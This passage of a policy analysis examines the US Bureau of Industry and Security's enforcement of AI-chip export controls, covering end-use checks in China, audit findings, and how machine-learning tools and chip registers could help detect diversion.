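In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made about 1,500 end-use checks a year and had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. They worked from 10 locations, three of which opened in 2022, according to BIS's reply to the Commerce Department inspector general's Russia audit. If these officers made four-fifths of the checks, they averaged about 110 each a year, or roughly two a week, usually across several countries. BIS reports that in fiscal 2025 it checked goods in 73 countries and that officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the visits. The 2027 budget request would pay for 40 more officials abroad.

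A specialist in the United States has to pick a shipment before an officer can visit anyone. Eight specialists picked the Russia-related checks, and the auditors found that their methods differed. One searched the past 12 months of shipments, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not say whether they used BIS's written priorities, and one did not know them. The auditors had criticised the same problem in 2020, and BIS had responded with guides that explained how to enter data but not how to choose a target. Better instructions would cost very little, so the problem is more BIS's management than its budget.

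### What China allows

The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) report on BIS, by Michael McCaul's staff, describes the terms of the classified 2004 agreement that governs checks in China. China permits one full-time American officer for these checks, although another passage in the report mentions two. In most countries BIS can ask to see an item for up to five years after it ships, but in China it has only 180 days, and Chinese officials can refuse. Even when they agree, more than 100 days can pass between the request and the visit.

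Suppose a server ships to Shanghai on 1 January and BIS waits until 30 June, the last permitted day, to request a visit. If the visit takes 100 days to arrange, the officer arrives in early October, when the buyer has had the server for about nine months and may have known about the visit for three. A buyer who hears nothing by the end of June can pass the server on in July with almost no risk of a check. Stephen Coonen, a former Defense Department official whose work the report drew on, calls the agreement "an invitation for diversion".

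From 2016 to 2021, BIS made an average of 55 checks a year in China, where about 4,000 licences were active. Even if every check had concerned a licensed sale, BIS would have needed about 73 years to check each licence once. Licences are a better basis for comparison than total exports, because most exports are harmless. More money would do little to improve this ratio while China permits only one officer.

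In October 2022 BIS changed its approach and adopted a policy of penalizing buyers whose governments delayed checks. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe it, BIS would put a company on the Unverified List if its government had failed for 60 days to allow a check. If the government kept obstructing, a further 60-day process would move the company to the Entity List. In the same fiscal year, BIS approved almost four times as many checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong as in the year before, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

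| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks approved | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

China also lifted its pandemic restrictions during fiscal 2023, so the policy does not explain all of the improvement. But nothing suggests that China had agreed to admit more officers, so the threat of listing may well have achieved more than extra posts could have. The threat depends on BIS being willing to list companies, and BIS listed none for more than nine months from October 2025.

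BIS did not use all the access it had. Of the 642 checks in the table, 99 were still open in its case system at the time of the audit. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of them, which covered goods worth about $1.75 million. BIS had the auditors redact the descriptions of these goods. It has lost the right to see any that went to mainland China, unless someone requested the visit in time. Officers had made visits for most of the other 76 checks, but specialists had not rated the results or sent them to a supervisor, and half of these files had been open for more than a year. As a result, 13 Chinese parties with bad results were missing from BIS's watch list, and specialists had not opened investigative leads after five of the checks.

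BIS's managers learned about these files from the auditors. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but rejected its conclusion that enforcement of the China controls was inadequate, because the auditors had examined only end-use checks. The objection is reasonable. The audit counts steps that staff missed, and nobody knows whether any of the 23 unvisited buyers diverted anything.

### What a visit can prove

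An officer on site can compare the machines in the room with the shipping papers. A match shows that the machines were there that day, but not whether they will still be there a week later or who uses them over a network.

Even the match can be misleading. The Justice Department alleges that the Super Micro case involved thousands of replica servers meant to create a false match. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes surveillance footage of one defendant and a broker using a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial-number stickers, then reattaching them so that the replicas looked genuine.

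An officer could defeat this trick by choosing a few machines at random and asking to see them switched on. If half of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, the chance that ten random picks are all genuine is about one in a thousand. If a fifth are replicas, it is about 11 percent. The officer would need power at the site, the buyer's cooperation and enough training to recognise the chip. The inspector general's auditors reviewed the June 2011 edition of the manual on conducting checks, which BIS issued more than a decade before it controlled AI chips.

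A supervisor in Washington gives the check its final rating, usually based on the officer's trip report. In the Russia audit, 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors reviewed had no shipping records or evidence from the site in the case system. Specialists found more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Photographs from a visit can help someone who later doubts the rating only if they are on file. Many of the favourable ratings may therefore rest on one officer's account of one visit.

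### What Chinese sources reveal

The best-known figure on language skills is that BIS had one employee who spoke Mandarin. The Foundation for American Innovation gives this number, adds that it had recently risen to two, and cites the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's report, however, attributes the figure to a former BIS official, who told committee staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin during that official's tenure. The report does not give the dates of that tenure. The committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) lists hiring people with language skills among its recommendations.

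BIS must get Chinese-language help from more than one or two people. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a 2022 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that researching one Entity List addition takes weeks or months. At four weeks each, two people doing nothing else would finish about two dozen a year. BIS added 465 parties in 2023, many of them Chinese, so other agencies, contractors or commercial databases must have helped with the reading. But an agent with a live case can't always wait for another agency's translator. In 2022 Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said that the lack of Chinese speakers could hinder both investigations and new listings, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce lacks intelligence resources to keep U.S.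 tech from fueling Chinese cyberthreat*. That is an expert's judgement, and nobody has counted the cases BIS missed for this reason.

Suppose an American distributor receives an order for servers from a Shenzhen company calling itself Hongda Technology. The name is not on the Entity List, and the company has a plausible English website. But "Hongda" could stand for 宏达, 鸿达 or 弘达, which are different names in Chinese, and Chinese firms can choose their English names freely, so the English name may not be enough to identify the company.

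China's company register lists each firm under its Chinese name and a unique code, so someone who reads Chinese can tell which Hongda this is. The entry shows that a company on the Entity List owns 60 percent of Hongda. The same person then searches government procurement notices for the Chinese name and finds that a military research institute recently awarded Hongda a contract for eight servers. The notice specifies an Nvidia chip and is dated two weeks before Hongda placed its order with the distributor.

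The 60 percent stake would have brought Hongda under the Affiliates Rule, but BIS has suspended that rule. The procurement notice is more useful to an agent because it names the likely end user. It would also be strong evidence of "knowledge" against a distributor who had read it and shipped anyway.

CSET did research of this kind before the government controlled AI chips, reading 24 public contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies had awarded for AI-related systems. Nearly all the chips it could identify were American designs, according to CSIS, which describes the purchases as made in defiance of US restrictions. That description is probably too strong. The House committee notes that graphics processors were not controlled for China before October 2022, and the restrictions on military buyers generally applied only if the seller knew who the buyer was. A distributor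 that sold to an ordinary-looking middleman may have broken no rule. The contracts therefore revealed a gap in the rules as well as possible violations, and BIS closed much of that gap in October 2022 by controlling the chips themselves.

CSET had also identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military in 2021. Only 8 percent (about 22) appeared in American export control and sanctions lists, according to the House committee. The research firm Kharon told the committee that it had found tens of thousands of Chinese entities that might meet the US criteria for military end users, while BIS's list of such users had 71. Kharon sells this kind of data, and "might meet the criteria" is a loose standard. Even so, outside researchers reading public Chinese documents were finding many more names than BIS had published.

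These sources are getting harder to use. The committee reports that Chinese authorities have restricted foreign access to company registration data and closed many public databases in response to American think tank reports on export controls. In March 2023 the authorities raided Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its local staff. Investigators can therefore lose access to a source by publishing what they found in it. For this reason, CSIS left out details of the sources BIS uses, at the request of officials. Hiring more people who read Chinese would help BIS less if they could no longer access the registration data.

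### What the records leave out

BIS has a lot of data, but the different kinds of record answer different questions.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| American export filing | Declared buyer, product, value, destination | Later movements abroad, false declarations |
| Licence file | What BIS approved, for whom and on what conditions | Sales that needed no licence, whether the goods shipped |
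| End-use check | Goods present on one day | Earlier and later use, remote customers |
| BIS background report | Risk that a foreign buyer poses | Companies that BIS has not researched |
| Chinese company register | Registered owners and managers | Owners hidden behind others, entries closed to foreigners |
| Chinese procurement notice | Buyer, product, winning supplier | Secret purchases, how the supplier got the goods |

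Export filings are most useful before goods leave the United States, while BIS can still stop the shipment. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, said in a 2022 speech that BIS had blocked 145 shipments since the new Russia controls began, partly by screening these filings (reported by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). In fiscal 2025, BIS recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods.

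Filings are much less useful against diversion through a third country. A filing that names a Malaysian buyer may be accurate about the first shipment, but if the server then goes on to China, there is no second American filing. If a factory in Taiwan ships a server straight to Malaysia, there is no American filing, even if American rules cover the server.

Matt Borman, who left BIS in 2025 after more than two decades, thinks the next big improvement would be data on goods leaving third countries. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, he says BIS did not gain real expertise on what was leaving the United States under its licences until George W. Bush's second term. He also says exporters use only about half of the licences BIS approves. Some of the missing data already exists, since reporters used trade records to trace Megaspeed's imports. BIS would have to buy such records or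 persuade foreign customs services to share them.

### Systems that do not connect

The government can also fail to use facts it already has. An exporter's licence application goes into an unclassified BIS system, and BIS sends it to the reviewing departments through USXPORTS, a classified system that Defense runs. BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified site and doesn't attach them to the applications. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes did not know a report existed.

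That is one reason some reviewers recommend denial just to see the file. This works because BIS emails the documents to departments that disagree, but it takes up senior officials' time and delays a licence that nobody may oppose. More reviewers would not solve the problem. BIS told GAO that being able to transfer documents from its own system into USXPORTS would help, but that Defense was responsible for adding functions to USXPORTS.

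The process for collecting licence data dates from 2006 and is still largely manual, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government relies on outdated manual processes to enforce restrictions*. But the inspector general's office concluded in another audit that BIS's approval process was adequate to reduce the risk of wrongly approving exports to China that might help its military. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the office also faulted BIS in that audit on unauthorised releases of controlled technology and software. Clumsy systems may therefore have slowed licensing more than they caused bad approvals.

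CSIS interviewed more than 50 people, including current and former officials, and nearly all of them complained about BIS's technology. BIS's main database of trade transactions held tens of billions of records, but the same search, run twice, might return different results. An analyst who found no shipments to a suspect company could not be sure there had been none. Analysts mostly worked with Google searches and Excel.

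The Russia audit supports part of this account. Specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked their targets in spreadsheets. New specialists without clearance for some systems worked from data that more experienced colleagues extracted for them. The case system could not combine sources or suggest checks, and staff had to retype the details of suspicious shipments because it could not import them. Despite these poor tools, BIS could still detect some cases, since Commerce's own monitoring picked up Megaspeed in 2024.

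### The productivity estimate

CSIS wrote that fairly modest investments in modern data tools could make BIS's analysts 5 to 10 times as productive, but it did not show a calculation or a trial. It reported one interviewee's estimate that enforcement officers spent 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analysing it, which allows a rough check of the claim.

In a 40-hour week, that officer searches for 32 hours and analyses for eight. If new tools reversed the proportions, as CSIS hoped, the officer would do four times as much analysis. If the tools eliminated searching, the officer would do five times as much. The low end of CSIS's range therefore assumes that searching takes no time, and the high end also requires each piece of analysis to take half as long. Better data could also make an hour of analysis more valuable, for instance by revealing a shared telephone number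 that no analyst would have found. That might justify a higher figure, but a trial would be needed to show it.

The report's funders included Accrete AI, a company that sells AI software. CSIS disclosed this, and the funding does not make the estimate wrong, but people who want BIS modernised have treated the estimate with too little caution.

CSIS also pointed out that the gains would be limited because BIS's analysts were already finding more companies to inspect than its agents could visit. Suppose analysts identify 200 suspects a year, agents can visit 100, and 20 of those turn out to be violators. If analysts identify 1,000 suspects instead, agents can still visit only 100. If the 100 strongest leads include 50 violators, BIS catches two and a half times as many as before. CSIS therefore recommended $18.4 million a year for 48 more enforcement posts as well as $25 million a year for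 technology and analysts.

### Modernisation since 2025

BIS told Senate investigators it needed $100 million to modernise its computer systems, but its 2025 budget request included only $3.5 million to begin the work, according to GAO. The White House decides what goes into a budget request, so BIS may have wanted to ask for more.

Borman said that BIS's use of advanced data analysis improved significantly under President Biden. In March 2026, BIS told the inspector general that it was already working to introduce automated analytical tools, "pending available funding", and it declined to study the cost of replacing its manual processes. Three months later, the China audit reported that the case system still could not flag overdue checks, so supervisors had to open the files one by one. BIS had no plans to add alerts because it intended to overhaul its computer systems, including the case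 system. In the meantime, it has promised to send the assistant secretary in charge of enforcement regular reports on the outcomes of checks. Managers could use these reports to prevent another backlog without new software.

It will be hard to tell whether new tools help, because BIS has never had a good measure of how well the old ones worked. GAO found in 2006 that BIS had not systematically evaluated its export control system. Twenty years later, the inspector general's auditors wrote that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much end-use checks improved compliance.

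BIS could begin to measure this by choosing some of its checks at random. Suppose it used a tenth of its 1,840 annual visits, or 184, to check randomly chosen shipments of AI servers, and found nine missing. That would put the share missing at about 5 percent, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9 percent. The result would be a minimum, since officers would not detect every replica, and it would leave out countries that refuse visits. But BIS would learn whether its analysts choose better than chance, and it would have a baseline for judging any new system. Analysts would have 184 fewer visits to aim at their strongest suspects.

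## What machine learning can add to enforcement

BIS's analysts search millions of shipping records by hand and differ in how they pick targets. Machine learning, software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases, could take over part of this work, mainly by matching names, tracing ownership, ranking shipments by risk and reading foreign documents. Most of the public evidence comes from banks and customs services, so it bears on AI chips only indirectly. In the leakage model, better software would raise *d*, the share of violations that officials detect, but it would not reduce sales that the rules allow.

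### Matching names

Sanctions screening works in two stages. A program first compares each customer's name with every name on the list and raises an alert when two are similar enough. An analyst then decides whether the alert concerns the listed person. Mistakes in the first stage are more dangerous, because nobody reviews a customer who triggers no alert.

In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested both stages on 12,200 invented bank customer records, 1,200 of which were for people on the British and EU sanctions lists, with names written as a Turkish bank might record them. The first-stage program found every listed person whose name matched the list exactly, but only 69 percent of those whose Arabic names had a Turkish spelling, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Adding embeddings, which represent names as numbers so that similar names lie close together,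 raised this to 74 percent.

Three language models then judged the alerts under a written policy. Huyut compared them with a simple rule that cleared customers only if their date of birth conflicted with the list. The rule sent 298 innocent customers to a senior investigator, while the models sent between 7 and 206. But the models cleared about 2 percent of the listed people, and the rule cleared none.

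Huyut's planned analysis had made the models look about as safe as the rule. But a programming error had given 21 of the listed customers dates of birth that conflicted with the list. When any of them raised an alert, the rule rightly cleared it, but the analysis counted this as a miss. Once Huyut excluded these customers, all three models failed the safety test. A bank or agency that tests a tool on its own data could make the same kind of mistake and never notice.

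In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on real watch lists and company registers. They assembled 755,540 pairs of similar records, most of which analysts had judged by hand, and tested matching programs on samples of them. The standard rule-based program wrongly matched 62 percent of the pairs that described different people or companies, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly matched 4 percent. The rule-based program missed about 0.5 percent of true matches and GPT-4o about 0.9 percent. In both studies, language models removed many more false alarms than rules did but missed slightly more real matches.

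The second study is weak evidence about Chinese companies. Only 0.4 percent of its names were in Chinese, Japanese or Korean script, and the language models made many of their errors when the two records used different scripts. BIS could avoid much of this problem by requiring exporters to give a Chinese buyer's registered name in Chinese, along with its registration code, which ordinary software can match exactly.

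### Mapping owners

The Bureau of Industry and Security's remote-access rule of November 2026 makes ownership central to chip controls by requiring data centres, foundries and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" of their customers by parties in China and other embargoed countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that buyers who want to evade controls often hide their ownership behind shell companies.

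A mapping program collects company registers, matches records that describe the same firm, and links firms to their shareholders, directors, addresses and telephone numbers. It then checks whether the links from the buyer lead to a listed company or a Chinese parent. Finally, it has to apply the legal test. If a listed company owns 60 percent of one firm, which owns 60 percent of another, its economic stake in the second firm is 36 percent. OFAC still treats both firms as blocked, because each is at least half owned by the company above it.

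Errors build up along such a chain. A program that identifies each company correctly 98 percent of the time will get a chain of five right only about 90 percent of the time. Companies also seem harder to tell apart than people. When OpenSanctions analysts compared similar-looking records, 49 percent of the company pairs described different firms, against 28 percent of the pairs of people. Finding which companies to compare may be harder still than judging any one pair. Huyut cites research by Gupta on corporate families in which the main obstacle was picking out possibly related companies from a large database.

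A shared telephone number or address can reveal a link between companies that no register records. CSIS gives the example of an Eastern European "tractor manufacturer" with the same telephone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military. But unrelated companies may also share a number or address, since one agent often registers many of them.

A map is also useful after a sale. Gregory Allen, a co-author of the CSIS report, suggested automatic alerts for changes that would invalidate a licence, such as a Russian takeover of the buyer, according to Nextgov's *US Export Controls 'in Urgent Need' of a Tech Upgrade, Experts Say*. Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, said the bureau could buy some of this as a service. The Heritage Foundation reports that the 2025 budget request included money for AI tools and automatic alerts. A House bill, H.R. 4920, would require BIS to adopt software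 that combines data and traces supply chains, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. Public tests of how often ownership tools name the wrong owner are hard to find, so BIS would need to run its own before relying on such a tool.

### Scoring shipments

The most detailed results come from customs fraud. Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) used records of 1.9 million imports into Nigeria from 2013 to 2017 to build DATE, a model that finds importers who understate the tax they owe. DATE builds decision trees, which sort past imports by simple questions, such as whether a shipment weighs more than 100 kilograms. A neural network then learns which combinations of answers matter for a particular importer and product. For each shipment, DATE estimates the probability of fraud and the extra tax an inspection would bring in.

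The researchers trained DATE on the earlier years and tested it on 276,440 imports from 2017, of which 2.24 percent were fraudulent. They compared methods by how many frauds inspectors would find by opening only the 1 percent of shipments each method ranked highest.

| How inspectors choose the 1 percent | Share that are fraudulent |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.2% |
| Highest declared value | 2.8% |
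| Most unusual, with no examples of fraud to learn from | 5.6% |
| Importers with the worst records | 11.4% |
| Standard decision trees trained on past fraud | 90.0% |
| DATE | 92.7% |

Most of the gain came from having past frauds to learn from. DATE's more elaborate design improved on standard decision trees by less than three percentage points. Nigeria had so many examples because its officers inspected almost every import. BIS checks under 1 percent of exports, so the method that looked only for unusual shipments may better indicate what BIS could expect at first.

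A flaw in the data may have made the trained models look more accurate than they are. For fraudulent imports, the researchers had only the values that officers corrected after inspection, not the false ones importers had first declared. The corrected values were on average 66 percent higher than those of a typical import, which could have made the frauds easier to recognise. The researchers ran extra tests with adjusted values, but a trial on new shipments would be more convincing.

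Nigeria began such a trial at two ports in March 2020. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced*, DATE detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. But 92.7 percent divided by 2.24 percent is about 41, so this figure may only repeat the result of the test on old data. In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) were less positive, concluding from the live pilot that changes in trade patterns "could be fatal to the model performance". The World Customs Organization (WCO) offers DATE to its members' customs services.

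Chip diversion would be harder for a model to detect than tax fraud. An importer who understates a car's value leaves a suspicious number on the form, but a Malaysian company that plans to send servers on to China can fill in the first declaration truthfully. A model would need other signs, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* mentions orders that do not fit the buyer's stated needs and configurations unsuitable for the declared location. Another sign is a mismatch between two countries' records of the same trade, like the $3.2 billion gap in server shipments between Malaysia and China. Customs researchers call this comparison mirror analysis, and *Predicting Customs Fraud Using Machine Learning and Mirror Analysis in Togo* found that combining it with machine learning improved fraud detection.

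### Why most alarms would be false

Tax fraud is common in the Nigerian data, but diversion is probably rare among all exports, which would make a model's flags much less reliable. Suppose exporters make 1,000,000 shipments in a year, 100 of which are diversions, and a model catches 90 percent of the diversions but wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful shipments. It flags 90 diversions and 9,999 lawful shipments, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. Analysts who review 500 of the flags at random would find about four diversions, while analysts who review 500 shipments without the model would usually find none.

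| Model and staff | Flags | Reviews | Diversions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent false alarms | 10,089 | 500 | 4 |
| 1 percent false alarms, more than twice the staff | 10,089 | 1,100 | 10 |
| 1 percent false alarms, ten times the staff | 10,089 | 5,000 | 45 |
| 0.1 percent false alarms, original staff | 1,090 | 500 | 41 |
| 0.1 percent false alarms, more than twice the staff | 1,090 | 1,100 | 90 |

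In this example, cutting the model's false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help reviewers find almost as many diversions as hiring ten times as many reviewers. BIS's 2027 budget request would slightly more than double its enforcement posts. Reviewers would find ten diversions with that increase alone, 41 with the lower false alarm rate alone, and, with both, all 90 that the model can catch.

A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is within reach for some tasks. In the Nigerian test, when inspectors opened the 1 percent of imports that DATE ranked highest, it caught 41 percent of the frauds and wrongly selected about 0.075 percent of lawful imports. With the same rates but only 100 diversions per million shipments, about 5 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 93 percent in Nigeria, because there would be far fewer violations to find.

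Rule design can make diversions easier to detect by reducing the number of shipments the software has to search. If BIS could limit the search to 10,000 shipments of AI servers that contained the same 100 diversions, even the first model would flag 90 diversions and only 99 lawful shipments. Analysts could review all 189 and have time left over. Narrowing the search is easier for AI chips than for the ordinary components that Russia buys, because a distinct code covers the chips.

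Someone still has to investigate the flags. If an analyst reviews one flag a day and works 220 days a year, the 10,089 flags would take 46 analysts a full year, while 1,090 flags would take five. The 90 real diversions would then become 90 cases, which would occupy about four agents at BIS's average of 23 cases per agent, or nine to 15 at the FBI's six to ten. Kessler says his officials already have more leads than they can handle, so a model with many false alarms could make enforcement worse by taking agents away from good cases. Former BIS official Matt Borman told an audience that the bureau needs "enough individuals who can pull all that together", Export Compliance Daily reported.

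A hit from a model also does not guarantee action. Commerce's monitoring had already flagged Megaspeed, so a more accurate model would not have led to an earlier listing.

### Can language models replace Chinese readers?

Language models can also work as agents, running searches and using other software over many steps to finish a task. An agent could run the register and procurement searches that revealed who was behind Hongda Technology, the invented Shenzhen buyer whose English name fits several Chinese companies. It would then draft a lead for an investigator, linking every claim to the original document.

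Huyut lists studies that tested agents on similar jobs, such as searching the news for damaging reports about bank customers and sorting money-laundering alerts. The trials closest to BIS's own work concern classification, which means deciding which control list code covers a product. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening* (Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues, 2025) tested how GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged descriptions of British research projects against the UK control list. Based on more than 1,400 outputs, it concluded that the models could help with early screening but needed structured instructions and human oversight.

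The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tested a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on American classification questions. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the model identified an Nvidia accelerator board from a photograph alone and correctly combined different parts of the regulations. But the questions were few and short, and in some, the figures in the description matched the thresholds in the rule, which hinted at the answer. IAPS called the results promising and urged BIS to run a pilot with realistic documents.

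IAPS also explains that a model saves no work unless it classifies at least as reliably as an officer. Otherwise, an officer has to check every answer, which takes as much effort as doing the classification.

Research on foreign buyers is different, because an answer that takes days to find may take minutes to check. Suppose an investigator has 200 Chinese procurement notices to read, each takes five minutes, and three of them matter. Reading them all takes about 17 hours. If an agent reads them instead, and the investigator checks the three it selected and 20 that it rejected, the investigator's work takes about two hours. One reader could then do the work of eight or nine. These numbers are invented, but the gain is near the top of CSIS's estimate of five to ten times for analysts, and that estimate looks reasonable for this one task.

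That is a good argument that language models remove the shortage of Chinese readers, and it is probably mostly right about the reading itself. Still, BIS would need some people who know Chinese. A check of 20 rejected notices would have only about a 10 percent chance of catching one important notice that the agent wrongly rejected. Someone has to interview witnesses, swear to translations in court, and notice when a translation misses the significance of a military unit's name. A language model also cannot read a company register that China has closed to foreigners.

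Security rules also limit which information the model can use. IAPS suggests ChatGPT Enterprise for a pilot because it has the federal approval needed to handle the unclassified but sensitive information in licence applications. That approval does not cover the classified site that holds BIS's background reports on foreign buyers. An agent with access only to public sources and licence files could repeat work BIS has already done.

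BIS could test the claim cheaply by giving an agent the Chinese procurement documents in which C4ADS found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. It could then count how many of the 12 the agent finds, how many other buyers it names, and how many of those others turn out to be real.

### Learning from few cases

Kim, Tsai and colleagues trained DATE on about 64,000 confirmed frauds. By comparison, Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, and the bureau completed 53 administrative cases, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Many of the convictions listed were for guns and none were for AI chips, so a model trained on them would be good at detecting gun parts bound for Mexico but almost useless for detecting servers bound for Shenzhen.

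*GraphFC* (2023) proposes a way for customs services to train a model when they inspect few shipments. It connects declarations in a network so that the model can also learn from uninspected ones. BIS could use the same idea, since one confirmed diversion through a freight forwarder is evidence about the forwarder's other customers. But a network can also spread a false label. If a buyer fools an inspector with replica servers, BIS records a favourable check, and the model learns to treat the buyer and the companies connected to it as safe.

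A model can also become less reliable over time because its own rankings determine its new training data. Officers inspect the shipments it ranks highest, so it gets more data on the kinds of fraud it already detects and none on those it ranks low. Kim, Mai and colleagues measured this effect with records from three African countries that had inspected nearly everything, so the researchers knew which shipments were fraudulent. They simulated several years in which officers inspected 10 percent of imports. In one version, officers inspected only the shipments the model ranked highest. In the other, they chose a tenth of their inspections at random.

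| Country | Average fraud rate | Top suspects only | With a tenth chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1.6% | 60% | 62% |
| N | 4.1% | 83% | 84% |
| T | 8.2% | 16% | 57% |

The last two columns show the extra tax that officers collected in the final weeks of the simulation, as a share of what perfect choices would have brought in. In countries M and N, random inspections made little difference. In country T, where imports of some goods moved to new source countries, the model without random inspections found almost nothing of value. Random inspections therefore lose little revenue when the model works well and keep it from failing when trade shifts. This matters for chip controls because smugglers have already shown that they will change countries.

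The same problem affects insurers, who learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends giving every claim some chance of investigation, with the highest chance for the most suspicious ones. BIS's past choices about what to check have already left gaps in the training data for a model. For example, a model trained on the Russia-related checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 would have had no Georgian violations to learn from, because officers made no checks there.

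### Evaders who adapt

Smugglers adapt to detection software as they do to inspectors. Former officials told CSIS that the Russian and Chinese militaries can sometimes set up a shell company to buy American technology in days, while BIS may take years to uncover one. In Nigeria, importers with no earlier record had a fraud rate of 2.5 percent in the test year, against 1.6 percent for the most active importers. Kim and colleagues suspected that importers were taking new identities to escape their records. DATE still found many of the frauds by new importers because it also used data on the goods and their declared values.

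Some importers might work out how a model behaves and design their declarations to pass. Kim, Mai and colleagues suggest switching to random selection when a model suddenly becomes unreliable, since nobody can design a shipment to avoid a random choice. Smith and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion, so their high name-matching scores come from people and companies who were mostly not trying to fool that program.

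A model can still help enforcement when smugglers adapt to it, even if it never flags a shipment. A smuggler who had to split a volume like that in the Super Micro case among a hundred new companies to avoid the model would need more accomplices, bank accounts and false customers, and any of the people involved might talk to investigators.

### Errors, explanations and courts

In the example with a million shipments, the first model flags 9,999 lawful ones. Customs officers may have to go through hundreds of packages to inspect one shipment, and Kim and colleagues mention the work of "pacifying angry traders" who face delays and extra costs. The burden also falls unevenly, because new importers have no good record to offset a suspicion and people with common names are more likely to be falsely matched. Pakistan's list of banned persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood, who have different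 fathers and identity numbers. The rule-based matching program in the OpenSanctions test gave them a score of 0.98 out of 1 for being the same man.

For ordinary trade in low-risk goods, a language model that removes such matches may be fairer than an old rule. But innocent customers need a way to discover and correct errors. Huyut notes that EU anti-money-laundering law will require "meaningful human intervention" in many AI-based decisions about bank customers from July 2027, and will let customers obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. In the United States, IAPS expects that federal rules would normally treat AI classification of exports as a high-impact use that requires extra safeguards, although BIS could obtain an exemption for a pilot.

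A model's explanation helps only if it matches the real reason for the decision. In Huyut's test, one of the three models cleared alerts that, by its own written reasoning, it should have escalated. Investigators should therefore treat a model's reasons as suggestions about where to look, and check them against the records.

This matters most in criminal cases, because a risk score can't prove what the seller knew. The shipping papers, messages and procurement notices it leads to may be strong evidence of that, if investigators collect them properly and a witness, such as one of the engineers BIS wants to hire, can explain them.

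Software can help sooner with decisions that require less proof. BIS can stop a shipment for a closer look, refuse a licence, or put a buyer on the Entity List, and a well-sourced draft from an AI agent could support any of these decisions within days. But the lower standard makes mistakes more likely. If officials confuse two companies named Hongda, a listing could cut an innocent one off from American suppliers. Before officials vote on a listing, someone who reads Chinese should confirm that the documents and the draft refer to the same company.

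## What this means for governing AI compute

Better software helps BIS find violations in the records it already has, while rules can create new records by making companies report facts that an official can check quickly. Compute governance, which steers AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs, depends on such rules because no government is likely to hire enough inspectors to watch every large data centre in the world.

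*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* surveys checks that BIS could introduce within about a year. It favours those in which private companies do most of the work, arguing that BIS would still be short of resources even with the $450 million requested for 2027. Four designs could reduce the number of staff BIS needs.

| Design | Who does the work | What officials can check | Easiest way to defeat it |
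|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with random inspection | Makers, sellers and owners report; inspectors sample | Whether a given chip is where the register puts it | Keep chips off the register |
| Location verification | Chip makers run servers that contact the chips | Whether a chip answered fast enough to be nearby | Leave the chip offline |
| Duties on chip makers and server builders | Sellers investigate their buyers | Sellers' files against shipping records | Set up a convincing front company |
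| Customer checks by cloud providers | Providers identify customers and count the computing power they use | Usage logs, bills, electricity use | Split the work among several providers |

### A register and 300 random checks

CNAS proposed a register of advanced chips in 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a version in which makers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a ledger, and each chip gets a unique physical identifier at the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that if a chip disappears, its last recorded holder should be responsible. Each company in the chain would then have a reason to check its buyers carefully.

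*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors would choose chip identifiers at random from the register's list for a site, get access to those chips from the operator, and check that each one is there.

They would need surprisingly few checks. Suppose 1 percent of registered chips are missing. Each random check then has a 99 percent chance of finding the chip in place, and the chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

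1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The same 300 checks work for a register of 100,000 chips or 10 million, because the result depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the register.

| Share missing | Chips missing per million | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
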